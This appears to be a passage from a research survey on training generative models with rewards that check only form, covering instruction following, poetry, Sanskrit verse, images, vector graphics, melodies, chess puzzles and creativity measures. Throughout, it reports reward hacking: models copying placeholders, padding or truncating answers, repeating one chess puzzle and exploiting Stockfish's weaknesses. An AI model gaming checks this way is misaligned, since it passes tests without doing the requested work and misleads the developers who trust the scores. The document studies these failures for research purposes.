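### Setting traps for shortcuts

A low rating does not tell a developer what went wrong. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, wrote trap prompts that invite particular shortcuts, with a program to recognise each one. For instance, a prompt may ask for a blog title in double angle brackets and show the word "title" in such brackets as an example. A model that copies the example instead of inventing a title has fallen into the trap. The programs look for four patterns:

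- copied placeholders, such as the word "title" or "name" in brackets;
- list entries with nothing in them;
- repetition to reach a count, such as "p p p";
- section markers copied from the prompt with no proper section to follow.

The hack rate is the share of trap prompts where the model's answer shows at least one pattern. Guo and colleagues kept the traps out of the reward, so training did not reward the model for avoiding them.

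One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,625 prompts. When only programs scored the answers, the hack rate peaked at 65.7%. It stayed high with a KL penalty, and it fell only slightly when a language model also scored criteria such as style and coherence. Adding a check on whether the answer served the request's purpose lowered it much more. The prompts were written to provoke shortcuts, so ordinary requests should produce fewer. But the programs detect only four shortcuts and would miss others, such as a one-word answer like "config".

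One of their models scored 90.0% on IFEval without the check for purpose, while their best model with the check scored 87.4%. A developer choosing by IFEval would therefore have picked the model that cheated more.

The low scores do not show how strange the answers are. One prompt asked whether a review of a permanently closed restaurant was positive or negative. The answer had to be in capitals, with at least two phrases in italics and fewer than three uses of the letter "y". The model replied "IT IS ITALIC TEXT OF TEXT IS SO TEXT OF THE DAY", with the placeholder words in italics. Another prompt asked which basketball team is based in Plymouth and required at least two placeholders in square brackets. The model put "author", "team", "place" and "city" in brackets throughout its reply and never named the team, the Plymouth Raiders.

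Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to imitate its own passing answers. The prompts were deliberately difficult, and even with 64 samples per prompt, only about 40% of them produced a passing answer. Imitation may be safer than reinforcement learning, but the model's IFEval score went from 72.64 to 72.09, so the model learned nothing useful about the constraints.

### Five ways to pass without doing the work

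The bad answers in these studies fall into five overlapping groups.

| Failure | Example | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | The flower-shop answer, made of five bold words | The program counts the required words and does not test the sentences around them |
| Padding | The same answer, repeated towards 972 words | A repeated word adds as much to the count as a new one |
| Truncation | "config" as an explanation of a function | Fewer words mean fewer chances to break a rule |
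| Ignoring the request | Five numbers in place of an explanation | The program never compares the answer with the request |
| Exploiting the checker | The word "title" in brackets, in place of a title | The program looks for the brackets and accepts anything inside them |

How a model fails depends largely on the constraint. Minimums encourage padding because a model can easily satisfy "use this word five times" by repeating the word. Limits such as "use no word more than five times" encourage truncation, since writing almost nothing is an easy way to comply. A developer can therefore guess the likely failure before training begins.

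Programmers can fix some of a checker's faults, for example by making it reject the word "title" as a title. But the answer "config" uses no word more than five times, so a more accurate word counter would still pass it. A minimum length would rule out that answer but would reward padding.

In creative work, a fixed form rules out some of these routes. A haiku with a strict syllable count can't be a one-word answer or repeat endlessly, so its likely failures are filler and straying from the subject. A story with a minimum length and a list of required words is more vulnerable, because it can be exploited in the same ways as the flower-shop prompt.

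### Poems, songs and long stories

The prompts in all these experiments were mostly general requests, such as questions, explanations and summaries. Most studies of reinforcement learning for creative writing reward quality along with form, so they cannot show the effect of rewarding form alone.

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a model to write texts of many thousands of words. A language model first estimated a suitable range of lengths for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A text within the range got the full length reward of 1. For a shorter text, the reward was its length divided by the lower limit, and for a longer one, the reward fell steadily, reaching zero at a maximum length. If the request was for a 3,000-word essay, a 1,350-word text would earn 0.5, and repeating the whole text once would raise the reward to 1.

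Wu and colleagues warned that models may reach the target length with nearly identical paragraphs, so alongside the length reward they penalised repetition and added a score from a reward model trained on human preferences about writing. With all three rewards and no KL penalty, the writing improved steadily according to a judge model, which compared it with other models' work on 100 writing tasks. This suggests that a length reward need not ruin the writing when it is combined with other rewards. They did not report a run with the length reward alone, so their results don't show whether it would have led to padding.

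The reward for *LyriCAR*, the lyric-translation system, included a language model's judgment of the translation as well as checks on line breaks, syllable counts and rhyme. To save computation, the developers used the model only when a sample's score was in a middle range. This cut the judging by about 80%, so most samples were probably scored on form alone. Translation quality still rose on two standard automatic measures, from 16.87 to 21.37 on BLEU and from 77.37 to 81.12 on COMET.

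This apparent counterexample to the instruction-following results comes from an easier setting. The KL weight rose from 0.01 to 0.1 during training, 10 to 100 times the weight that Yoon and colleagues used in their main runs. The task also supplies the content, since the model translates an existing song. It is hard to tell how much the occasional verdicts contributed, because there was no form-only run for comparison and there were no human ratings.

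*Generate and Revise* (Zugarini, Pasqualini and colleagues, 2021) describes a poetry system rewarded only for form. The system predates today's chatbots and used small networks trained on about 684,000 four-line stanzas from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. One network drafted a stanza, a second picked a word to replace, and a third proposed the replacement. Only the second network was trained with reinforcement learning. It received −1 for each step until the stanza matched a required rhyme scheme, and +1 when it did.

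The average total reward on a constant supply of new stanzas rose from −14.8 to −12.4, on a scale from −30 to 1, so the system was learning, though slowly. In one stanza it changed "the children of the people's brood" to "the children of the people's way", to rhyme with "play". In another, snow that "has risen in the wintry sky" became snow that "has risen in the wintry night away", to rhyme with "decay". Both changes improved the rhyme but made less sense. Still, the system could hardly have ended up producing strings of keywords, because reinforcement learning never altered the network that proposed the words.

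Zugarini and colleagues had no one rate these poems, although they had carried out a human evaluation in earlier work. They reasoned that the reward already measured rhyme and called it "a direct way to assess the revised poem quality", which treats form and quality as the same thing. Two printed examples are too few to show what happened to the poems on average.

Human ratings of poems or stories written under a purely formal reward are scarce. The closest substitute here is a study that used no reinforcement learning. In *Chandomitra*, Jagadeeshan, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) had models turn English prose into Sanskrit verse in a 32-syllable metre that restricts where light and heavy syllables can go. For one model, they enforced the metre during writing. At each step, a program took the 25 most likely next tokens, discarded those that broke the pattern, and chose the most likely one left.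 This is harsher than filtering whole poems, because the model can't go back and rewrite a line that has left it with only awkward ways to continue.

The method produced valid metre 99.86% of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned a larger model on examples of such verse and let it write freely, and it produced valid metre 52.5% of the time. Three doctoral scholars in Sanskrit rated both models' verses on a sample of 40 inputs. The verses with enforced metre averaged 2.225 out of 5 for poetic quality, while the freely written ones averaged 3.85.

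Much of that gap could come from the difference between the models. The one with enforced metre was a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, and the other was a general language model with 12 billion. The experts also rated separate parts of the sample, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed. An automatic comparison within the smaller model avoids both problems. After fine-tuning, the model wrote valid metre only 1.69% of the time without enforcement, and enforcing the metre lowered its score for similarity to the English meaning from 68.33 to 64.91. Without fine-tuning, enforcing the metre lowered that score from 79.33 to 64.96.

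The experts also scored metre and grammar together, from 0 to 1. The model with almost perfect metre scored 0.65, below the 0.725 for the model that got the metre right about half the time. Jagadeeshan and colleagues attribute the lower score to broken grammar.

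## What happens when the work is an image, a melody or a chess puzzle?

Image generators can also lose quality when the reward covers only what a program can check, and one image experiment isolates the effect of the KL penalty. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model that makes a picture from a text prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Normally only the starting noise is random in this kind of model, so the researchers added some randomness to each step to let the training try alternatives. The rest of the training works as it does for haiku.

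### Four giraffes and a shop sign

Liu and colleagues trained separate models on two kinds of prompt. One kind asks for objects in given numbers, colours and positions, such as "a photo of four giraffes". An object detector finds the objects, and a wrong count loses reward in proportion to the error:

r = 1 − |number found − number requested| / number requested

An image with three giraffes gets a reward of 0.75, as does an image with five. For colours and positions, part of the reward is for the right count and the rest is for the right colour or position.

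The other kind asks for a sign with given words on it. Text-recognition software reads the sign, and the number of single-character corrections needed is divided by the length of the text. The reward is 1 minus that fraction, with a minimum of zero. A sign that should read "OPEN LATE" but reads "OPEN LATF" has one error in nine characters and earns 0.89. Neither reward has a term for how the picture looks.

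Accuracy on GenEval, a standard test of object prompts, rose from 63% to 95%, and accuracy on lettering rose from 59% to 92%. The training prompts for objects came from GenEval's own templates, so some of the GenEval gain may come from familiarity with the wording. But the skill did carry over to larger numbers of objects, since a model trained on prompts for two to four objects improved from 13% to 48% on prompts for five or six.

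Liu and colleagues then measured the quality of pictures from models trained with and without a KL penalty. In this table, the aesthetic score is a model's estimate of how attractive a picture is, DeQA estimates its technical quality, and ImageReward predicts human preference.

| Model | Accuracy on its task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63% objects, 59% lettering | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
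| Objects, no penalty | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Objects, with penalty | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering, no penalty | 93% | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering, with penalty | 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |

Every quality score fell without the penalty, but the scores stayed close to the original or improved when it was added. The model learned its task about equally well either way, though training took longer with the penalty. Yoon and colleagues found a different result for a small language model, where a stronger penalty protected quality mainly by preventing the model from learning.

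The quality scores, however, come from DrawBench, a general collection of prompts, and not from the prompts for counting or lettering. Like the AlpacaEval 2 result for Tülu 3, they concern ordinary requests, so they don't show whether pictures of exactly four giraffes became uglier.

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had twelve expert evaluators compare pairs of pictures from 100 prompts for each reward. The evaluators judged pictures from a model trained with Flow-GRPO's lettering reward to be worse than the original model's in both aesthetics and quality. This training apparently used no KL penalty, since Mao and colleagues tested a version with one separately. In that test, the penalty cut lettering accuracy from 91% to 80%, and the pictures still got worse. They argue that a heavy penalty stops the model from learning, while a light one fails to prevent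 reward hacking. They were promoting a rival method and may not have searched long for a good setting, but their result suggests that the setting Liu and colleagues found is easy to miss.

### Variety falls under quality rewards too

In *AR-GRPO*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded an image generator with learned scores for picture quality, realism and how well the image matched the request, with no form check. They then measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that look like real ones, and recall, the share of the real images' variety that the generated ones cover.

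| Model | Precision | Recall | Distance from real images (FID, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.46 | 5.46 |
| Trained with KL penalty | 0.86 | 0.40 | 5.91 |
| Trained without it | 0.88 | 0.32 | 7.83 |

Training improved the individual images but made the collection less varied. The penalty prevented more than half of the loss in recall, but not all of it. Liu and colleagues saw a more severe loss of variety when they rewarded Stable Diffusion with PickScore, a model of human preferences, and left out the penalty. Quality scores did not fall, but the pictures converged on one style, and different random starts gave nearly identical results. So a loss of variety does not by itself show that the reward measured only form.

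### Drawings written as code

A vector graphic is a picture stored as code, with instructions such as "draw a circle here". The obvious way to check its form is to test whether the code renders, but code that produces a blank page also passes.

*Back2Struct* (2026) describes a system that converts pictures of diagrams into editable vector graphics, using a reward designed to address this problem. The rendering check gives 0 or 1, and the system multiplies this by a score for how closely the rendered picture resembles the original. Even a blank page resembles the original somewhat, so the system calibrates the resemblance score for each diagram so that a blank page scores 0.

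Related systems faced the same shortcuts as the instruction-following experiments, padding and truncation. In *RefineSVG* (2026), a system for converting images to vector graphics, the model tended during training to add redundant shapes that lengthened the code without improving the picture. *GVR-Coder* (2026), a system for document and meeting diagrams, includes a reward for avoiding defects such as overlapping elements and overflowing text. A nearly empty diagram has few defects, so the developers added a reward for using about as many shapes as a reference drawing. None of the three systems was trained on the rendering check alone, so they show which shortcuts developers had to guard against, but not how bad the pictures would have become with only that check.

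### A rule book for melodies

Rules of musical composition were among the earlier rewards for form. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues (2016) started with a neural network that had learned from real songs to predict the next note of a melody. They wrote a set of rules inspired by a 1995 textbook on melodic composition and used reinforcement learning to train the network to follow them.

They also kept a frozen copy of the original network, and each note earned a reward for being likely under that copy as well as for obeying the rules:

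reward = log p(note | melody so far) + (rule score) / c

*Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017), a survey, describes c as the parameter that balances the style of the songs against the textbook rules. A larger c favours the style. The parameter has much the same effect as β, the weight of the KL penalty.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), another survey, the resulting melodies were more pleasing than those of alternative methods. The frozen copy probably contributed to this, but so did the rules. Networks of that period often repeated the same note too many times. The textbook's first rule was to avoid this, so obeying it removed a fault that listeners would have noticed.

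### Checking a chess puzzle

In a chess puzzle, the solver is given a position and has to find the best move. Chess engines can check much more of a puzzle than a syllable counter can check of a poem. To some extent, they can even check whether the solution is hard to see.

Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) used this at Google DeepMind in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*. They trained a model with 200 million parameters on about 4.4 million puzzles from Lichess, a chess website that extracts them from real games. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using three tests.

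1. The position must be legal. An illegal one earns −2.
2. The solution must be unique. The engine Stockfish estimates the chance of winning after each move, and the best move must beat the second best by at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. The solution must be counter-intuitive. Stockfish searches further and further ahead, and the program records the depth at which it first finds the winning move. A shallow search stands in for a player's first impression, so a move that appears only in a deep search gets a higher score. Capturing a piece lowers the score.

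A position that passes all three tests earns 1, and a legal position that fails either of the others earns 0.

A later study gives the third test as a formula: 0.8 × (depth / 50) − 0.1 × (value of captured piece / 9), with a threshold of 0.1. If the winning move captures nothing, the puzzle passes only if Stockfish needs a depth of at least 7 to find it. If the move captures a queen, which is worth 9, the depth must be at least 13.

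The first two tests are form checks, but the third is a quality signal that a program can compute. Feng and colleagues chose its weights so that it would rank 39 positions they considered counter-intuitive above 45 they did not. On a separate set of 41 positions, its average precision, a measure of how well it put the counter-intuitive ones first, was 0.74, compared with 0.38 for uniqueness alone. Among Lichess puzzles, the score rose with difficulty but had almost no correlation with popularity. The score measures one quality that people value in a puzzle, and a solver may care more about others.

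### The same puzzle again and again

At first Feng and colleagues added only a bonus for randomness. After several hundred training steps, nearly every position passed the tests, because the model was producing one puzzle over and over. Later it produced mostly illegal positions. A larger bonus stopped the repetition, but the model then crammed the board with pieces, and the average reward never rose above zero.

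The researchers responded by making novelty a condition of the reward. A new position had to differ from others in the same batch and from a sample of earlier successes by at least six edits to its written description, or roughly six pieces. The model met this requirement by changing pieces that had nothing to do with the solution while keeping the same tactic, so the researchers also compared the solutions and required a different first move. A third filter rejected positions that were too predictable to the model. With all three filters, training stayed stable for 5,000 steps.

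Another trick was to add surplus pieces. More than 30% of the generated puzzles had more pieces of some type than a player starts with, such as two white queens or three black knights. Such positions can be legal, because a pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become another piece, but they are rare in real games and players tend to dislike them. Feng and colleagues gave these puzzles no reward, and their share fell to about 5%. The team also used a KL penalty and mixed real Lichess puzzles into the training. The model also exploited weaknesses in the chess engine, Stockfish. If the losing side can give a series of pointless checks, Stockfish takes longer to detect the win, and the puzzle appears deeper than it is.

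After reinforcement learning, 2.5% of the model's positions had a unique, counter-intuitive solution, up from 0.22% before and slightly above the 2.1% among Lichess puzzles. Judged by reward alone, the failed run would have looked better, because its pass rate was about forty times as high, but it produced only one puzzle.

### What the players thought

Eight strong players rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect). All the puzzles had passed the tests for uniqueness and counter-intuitiveness, the sources had the same mix of themes, and the order was random.

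| Source | Realism | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.74 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Trained model, chosen by program | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Booklet, chosen by people | 2.59 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

The trained model's puzzles were more creative and more fun than those from Lichess, the source of its training data, though less so than the book puzzles. They were also the least realistic of the four sets, despite the piece limit and the KL penalty. (The paper's text ranks Lichess last for realism, but its averages put the trained model there.)

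The booklet scored highest for creativity and fun, but it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. Its puzzles came from several generation methods, and experienced players picked them from the top 50 for each theme. Its lead over the books in creativity, 2.48 against 2.39, is also well within the spread of the ratings.

The comparison included no puzzles from the model before reinforcement learning. Training made passing puzzles about eleven times as common, but we don't know whether it made them better or worse. In the instruction-following experiments, comparing passing responses from before and after training revealed the damage.

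Three well-known chess authors also reviewed the booklet. *Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewers rarely agreed on the best puzzles, though all three admired one in which White gives up both rooks and then quietly moves the queen to the far corner of the board. They also found some positions trivial or unrealistic, and the collection less deep than traditional endgame studies. Grandmaster Jonathan Levitt wrote that the compositions were "not yet at a prize-winning level". The reviewers were judging puzzles that the researchers had selected as the best of about four million generated positions.

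### Beauty that nobody rewarded

Chess writers have names for the patterns they admire, such as underpromotion, where a pawn promotes to a piece weaker than a queen, or the attacking withdrawal, where a piece retreats to attack. Feng and colleagues wrote programs to detect dozens of these themes, but ran them only on finished puzzles and did not use them in the reward. The themes were about as common in puzzles generated after reinforcement learning as in the Lichess data and the model's earlier output.

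This counts against the idea that a quality must decline if the reward leaves it out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof applies only where giving up an omitted quality increases what the proxy measures. A rook sacrifice doesn't make a solution any less unique. The themes had no reward of their own, but the reward for counter-intuitiveness may have encouraged them, since many are admirable precisely because they break a player's rules of thumb.

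But the detectors recognise patterns, which can be present without being beautiful. An early version counted a rook's retreat as an attacking withdrawal when the rook was only preventing checkmate. The researchers removed many such mistakes but found no way to measure whether a theme was central to the puzzle.

The checkmate patterns known as Anastasia's mate, the hook mate and the double bishop mate disappeared from the model's puzzles after training. None of the Lichess examples of these patterns had passed the test for counter-intuitiveness, so the reward did not encourage the model to produce them.

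### Two rewards, opposite results

In *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026) built a puzzle generator that accepts requests for themes such as a fork or a rook endgame. They ran reinforcement learning twice, each time requiring a legal position with a unique solution, the requested theme, no surplus pieces and enough novelty. A position that met these conditions earned 10 times its counter-intuitiveness score in the first run, and 1 plus 20 times that score in the second.

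| Share of positions | Before | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique solution and requested theme | 22.37% | 16.40% | 42.32% |
| Counter-intuitive, among those with a unique solution | 0.93% | 2.23% | 0.36% |
| Both unique and counter-intuitive, among all | 0.41% | 0.85% | 0.23% |

Run 2 nearly doubled the share of positions that met the request, but the puzzles became easier. The last row shows that hard puzzles became rarer in absolute terms, not just relative to easy ones, even though the reward still favoured them.

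The flat reward of 1 probably contributed a lot to this. By the end of run 2, positions that met the request had an average counter-intuitiveness score of about 0.0085. A position with that score received a reward of 1.17, and one that just reached the threshold of 0.1 received 3, about 2.6 times as much. Under run 1's formula, the same two positions would receive 0.085 and 1, a ratio of almost 12. If hard puzzles are difficult to produce reliably, a reward 2.6 times as large may not make up for the extra failures. The runs also differed in their KL weights, in the mix of themes and in whether the prompt fixed part of the winning move, so the formula may not be the whole explanation.

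In run 1, the model's solutions grew more alike, and training began to collapse after about 3,000 steps. In run 2, the prompts included randomly chosen moves that forced the model to find different solutions, and it trained for 25,000 steps without collapsing.

Run 1 did avoid one of the losses in the DeepMind study. Selkee and colleagues compared each position only with others that had the same requested theme, so easy themes did not compete with hard ones. The mate-in-one theme survived, even though such puzzles are almost never counter-intuitive. All of these results come from programs, and nobody rated the puzzles for enjoyment or beauty.

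### Where quality held up

In the image, melody and chess experiments where quality held up best, something besides the check kept the model close to human work. This was the KL penalty for images, the frozen network for melodies, and the penalty together with real puzzles for chess. Flow-GRPO provides the clearest evidence, since the models with and without the penalty had the same rewards. But the penalty can't be enough on its own, because it helped Yoon and colleagues' language model and Mao and colleagues' image model much less.

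The starting pass rates give no sign that the image task was easier to begin with. On prompts about the position of objects, Stable Diffusion began at 24% and reached 99% with the penalty. Yoon and colleagues' small model began at a similar level but barely improved under the penalty that preserved its quality.

A more likely difference is how much the constraint interferes with everything else. Moving a giraffe to the left of a bench doesn't have to make either of them blurrier, but avoiding repeated words limits what an explanation can say. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the measured and unmeasured tasks compete in the explanation and hardly at all in the image. Some of the chess themes even help a puzzle pass.

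The amount of bad work that can pass the check also matters. Changing one piece can ruin a chess puzzle's solution, whereas a required word counts wherever the model puts it. Even so, Feng's team had to look at the boards, notice each new trick and change the reward more than once, because a fixed check would have left them with the single puzzle.

By these standards, a haiku is a hard case, because the same words must fit the form and make sense, and nonsense can pass a check of form alone. A KL penalty could be added, but it would have to prevent most of the nonsense.

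## What counts as creative quality, and which measures of it could be used in training?

A KL penalty can at best keep a model close to the way it already writes. Training can improve the poems only if the reward includes a measure of quality, and choosing that measure requires some idea of what creative quality is.

### Original and effective

Psychologists mostly define a creative thing as one that is both original and effective. The usual wording comes from Runco and Jaeger's 2012 paper "The Standard Definition of Creativity", but researchers had used versions of the definition since the 1950s, often with "novel" in place of "original" and "useful", "valuable" or "appropriate" in place of "effective".

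Correct form doesn't guarantee originality or effectiveness. A haiku copied from an anthology can pass the 5-7-5 check without being original, and "tractor cheese maybe" passes as a five-syllable line without making sense. Form counts towards effectiveness when someone has asked for it, since a limerick is a poor answer to a request for a haiku.

Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, ask how to turn the definition into a score. Suppose originality and utility each run from 0 to 1. An aeroplane made of cinder blocks might score 1 for originality and 0 for utility. Averaging gives it 0.5, the same as a moderately original and useful invention that scores 0.5 on both. Multiplying gives the aeroplane 0, as the definition requires, but lowers the moderate invention to 0.25. Kim and Runco prefer the geometric mean, √(originality × utility), which gives 0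 for the aeroplane and 0.5 for the moderate invention.

Some psychologists want more criteria. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, adds surprise. Kim and Runco's formula also includes a term for intention, which they set at zero for anything a computer makes alone, so such work always scores zero for creativity. With that term, the formula can't serve as a reward, because every rollout would get the same score.

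### Testing a person and judging a work

Many creativity tests measure a person's divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied ideas for an open-ended problem. The best known are the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which date from 1966. They include tasks such as imagining what would follow from an improbable event, and raters score the answers on four dimensions:

- fluency, the number of meaningful ideas;
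- flexibility, the number of different kinds of idea;
- originality, how unusual the ideas are;
- elaboration, how much detail they contain.

Suppose someone is asked for uses of a brick and suggests building a wall, building a shed, propping a door open and grinding it into red pigment. Those are four ideas of three kinds. The pigment would probably score highest for originality, and instructions for grinding the brick would add elaboration.

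Such a score may help predict whether the person will write good stories, but training needs a score for the story itself. A test that works for people can also fail for language models. In the Divergent Association Task, people name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, and a program measures how far apart their meanings are. People's scores are stable over time and agree with their scores on other creativity tests. But when Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, gave the task to language models, no model family scored higher than nouns drawn at random from a dictionary.

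Nakajima and colleagues therefore wrote a version in which the words must also relate to a cue word. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Smaller model families often did best on this version, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and varied their words less.

### Fourteen questions about a story

In *Art or Artifice?* (2023), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues adapted the Torrance dimensions to finished short stories. Eight writers and writing teachers proposed 126 measures, which the researchers merged into fourteen yes-or-no questions called the Torrance Test of Creative Writing.

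They tried it on 48 stories averaging about 1,400 words. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote 12 more from one-sentence summaries of those stories' plots. The researchers followed the Consensual Assessment Technique, which relies on expert judgment, and recruited ten new experts who did not know where the stories came from. Three of them read each story. Each percentage below is the average pass rate for the questions in one dimension.

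| Dimension | What the questions ask about | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (5) | Pacing, scene against summary, literary devices, the ending, coherence | 92% | 44% | 38% |
| Flexibility (3) | Convincing points of view, inner life against action, surprising but fitting turns | 84% | 29% | 19% |
| Originality (3) | Ideas, absence of cliché, form | 77% | 10% | 24% |
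| Elaboration (3) | Sensory detail, complexity of characters, subtext | 81% | 27% | 23% |

Across all fourteen questions, the *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7%, Claude 1.3 passed 30.0%, GPT-4 27.9% and GPT-3.5 8.7%. These results are dated, but a gap remained two years later. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), professional writers judged individual expressions in fiction. Their odds of judging an expression creative were about half as high for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for *New Yorker* authors. That comparison used only five passages from each model, and stronger models have since replaced both.

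The Torrance writing test gives fairly consistent results when experts apply it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts averaged 0.41 on individual questions. They agreed least, at 0.27, on coherence and on the balance of scene and summary. Their total scores for each story correlated at 0.69. But some of the stories were by Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux and others were by GPT-3.5, which makes agreement easier. GRPO compares works written by the same model for the same prompt, so experts would probably agree less about them.

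At first, language models' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, got better results by having a judge model compare each story with the *New Yorker* story on the same plot. With this reference, Claude 3.5 put 75% of pairs in the same order as the experts, compared with 64% for the best model without one. But three machine-written stories for each of twelve plots make only 36 pairs, so the gain was about four pairs.

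### What fluency means on the page

The Torrance dimensions change meaning when researchers apply them to finished work. Torrance measured fluency by counting ideas, but in the writing test it covers matters such as pacing and endings. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) found it hard to count ideas in a one-sentence text built on a metaphor, so they used "fluency" for correct grammar and natural phrasing. In *CLIN*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) went back to counting ideas. A developer who rewards "fluency" could therefore be training a model to produce more ideas, better pacing or correct grammar, depending on the definition.

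The dimensions of creativity also don't matter equally to readers. For *CLIN*, five people rated 200 short Persian texts, including for creativity as a whole. The overall rating had a correlation of 0.58 with originality, but only 0.29 with fluency and 0.25 with elaboration.

Elaboration was the easiest of these to measure by program. Counting the different words in a text, leaving out common ones such as "the", gave a correlation of 0.67 with the raters' elaboration scores, compared with about 0.45 for the originality and fluency programs. So the most accurate program measures the quality least related to creativity, and a list of different words would score well on this count.

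### Three measures of novelty, worked by hand

Programs can measure novelty without a reader's judgment. Two lines from the earlier haiku, "Grey heron standing" and "tractor cheese maybe", show how the main methods work. The numbers in these examples are invented.

An n-gram is a run of n words, and n-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in a large collection of writing. The heron line has two runs of two words, "grey heron" and "heron standing". If both occur in the collection, its novelty is 0/2 = 0. If neither "tractor cheese" nor "cheese maybe" occurs, the nonsense line scores 2/2 = 1. Real systems use longer runs and search collections of up to trillions of words.

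Semantic distance relies on a model that turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) so that words with related meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Suppose the cosines for the three pairs of words in the heron line are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. They average 0.3, so the average distance is 0.7. If the cosines for the nonsense line are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, its average distance is 0.9.

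Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives each word in turn a probability p, based on the words before it, then for N words

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

The heron line's probabilities of 1/50, 1/2 and 1/10 multiply to 1/1,000, which gives a perplexity of 10. The nonsense line's probabilities of 1/5,000, 1/10,000 and 1/20,000 give a perplexity of 10,000.

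All three measures rank the nonsense line higher. Perplexity makes a particularly bad reward because it works directly against the factor that a form check leaves out, the probability of the response given the request. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how little of it would do harm. Suppose the reward is c times the logarithm of perplexity under the reference model, and every output has N tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is −(1/N) log π_ref(y), so the best policy is proportional to

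π_ref(y)^(1 − c/(Nβ))

At c = Nβ the exponent is zero, and every string of N tokens is equally likely, whether or not it makes sense. When c is larger, the least likely strings become the most common. For a haiku of 20 tokens and β = 0.001, the threshold is c = 0.02. At that weight, raising the perplexity from 10 to 10,000 adds only 0.14 to the reward. Adding a syllable check would not help much, since it would only restrict the random strings to those with the right syllable count.

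### Unusual phrases and creative ones

Saakyan and colleagues compared n-gram novelty with the judgments of close readers. Twenty-six professional writers judged expressions in *New Yorker* fiction and in passages by two open models, OLMo and OLMo 2. An expression counted as creative if it made sense alone, fitted its context and struck the judge as novel. The researchers measured n-gram novelty by calculating perplexity from word counts in the models' training data.

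A rise of one standard deviation in the measure of unusual wording roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. Still, about 91% of the judgments on the quarter of expressions scored as most novel were "not creative". The writers found only about 7% of all expressions novel, so a high share was to be expected.

The measure also missed good lines made of ordinary words. About a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average novelty, including "Even when you're here, you're not here". By contrast, GPT-5 described someone saying blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which was highly novel but, by the study's standard, did not fit its context.

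In the human-written *New Yorker* passages, novel expressions fitted their context as well as other expressions did, but in OLMo 2's passages, the odds of fitting fell by about 38% for each standard deviation increase in novelty. This difference matters for training because a good writer filters out nonsense before anyone measures novelty, whereas a model trained to raise the measure isn't rewarded for rejecting nonsense.

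### Do the measures agree?

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested four measures on three sets of texts that people had sorted, in various ways, into more and less creative groups. The Creativity Index is a form of n-gram novelty averaged over several lengths. The template rate is the share of texts that use a common sentence pattern, so a lower rate should mean more creative writing. Each cell below gives the figure for the more creative group first.

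| Measure | Film plots: human / model | Solutions: unconventional / conventional | Research papers: accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 7.03 / 7.36 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 8.62 / 8.50 |
| Template rate | 77.3% / 96.7% | 38.7% / 31.9% | 54.6% / 63.2% |
| Judge model's score | 2.69 / 2.02 | 3.02 / 2.60 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

No measure separated the groups in all three columns. Perplexity barely separated them anywhere, and in two columns the small difference was in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues conclude that perplexity mostly reflects how smoothly a text reads. The Creativity Index responds to wording, so it misses new ideas expressed in plain language. The template measure detects stock sentences, such as one saying that a character's life takes a turn when she meets someone. Such sentences are a fault in machine-written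 plots, but a standard sentence may be enough to describe an inventive solution.

The film plots are also an easier test than they look, because Lu and colleagues labelled all the human plots creative and all the machine ones uncreative. A measure could therefore do well just by recognising machine writing. The index depends heavily on its settings. On one reference collection, the gap between human and machine plots was 0.18 with runs of five words only and 0.05 with runs of five to eleven words.

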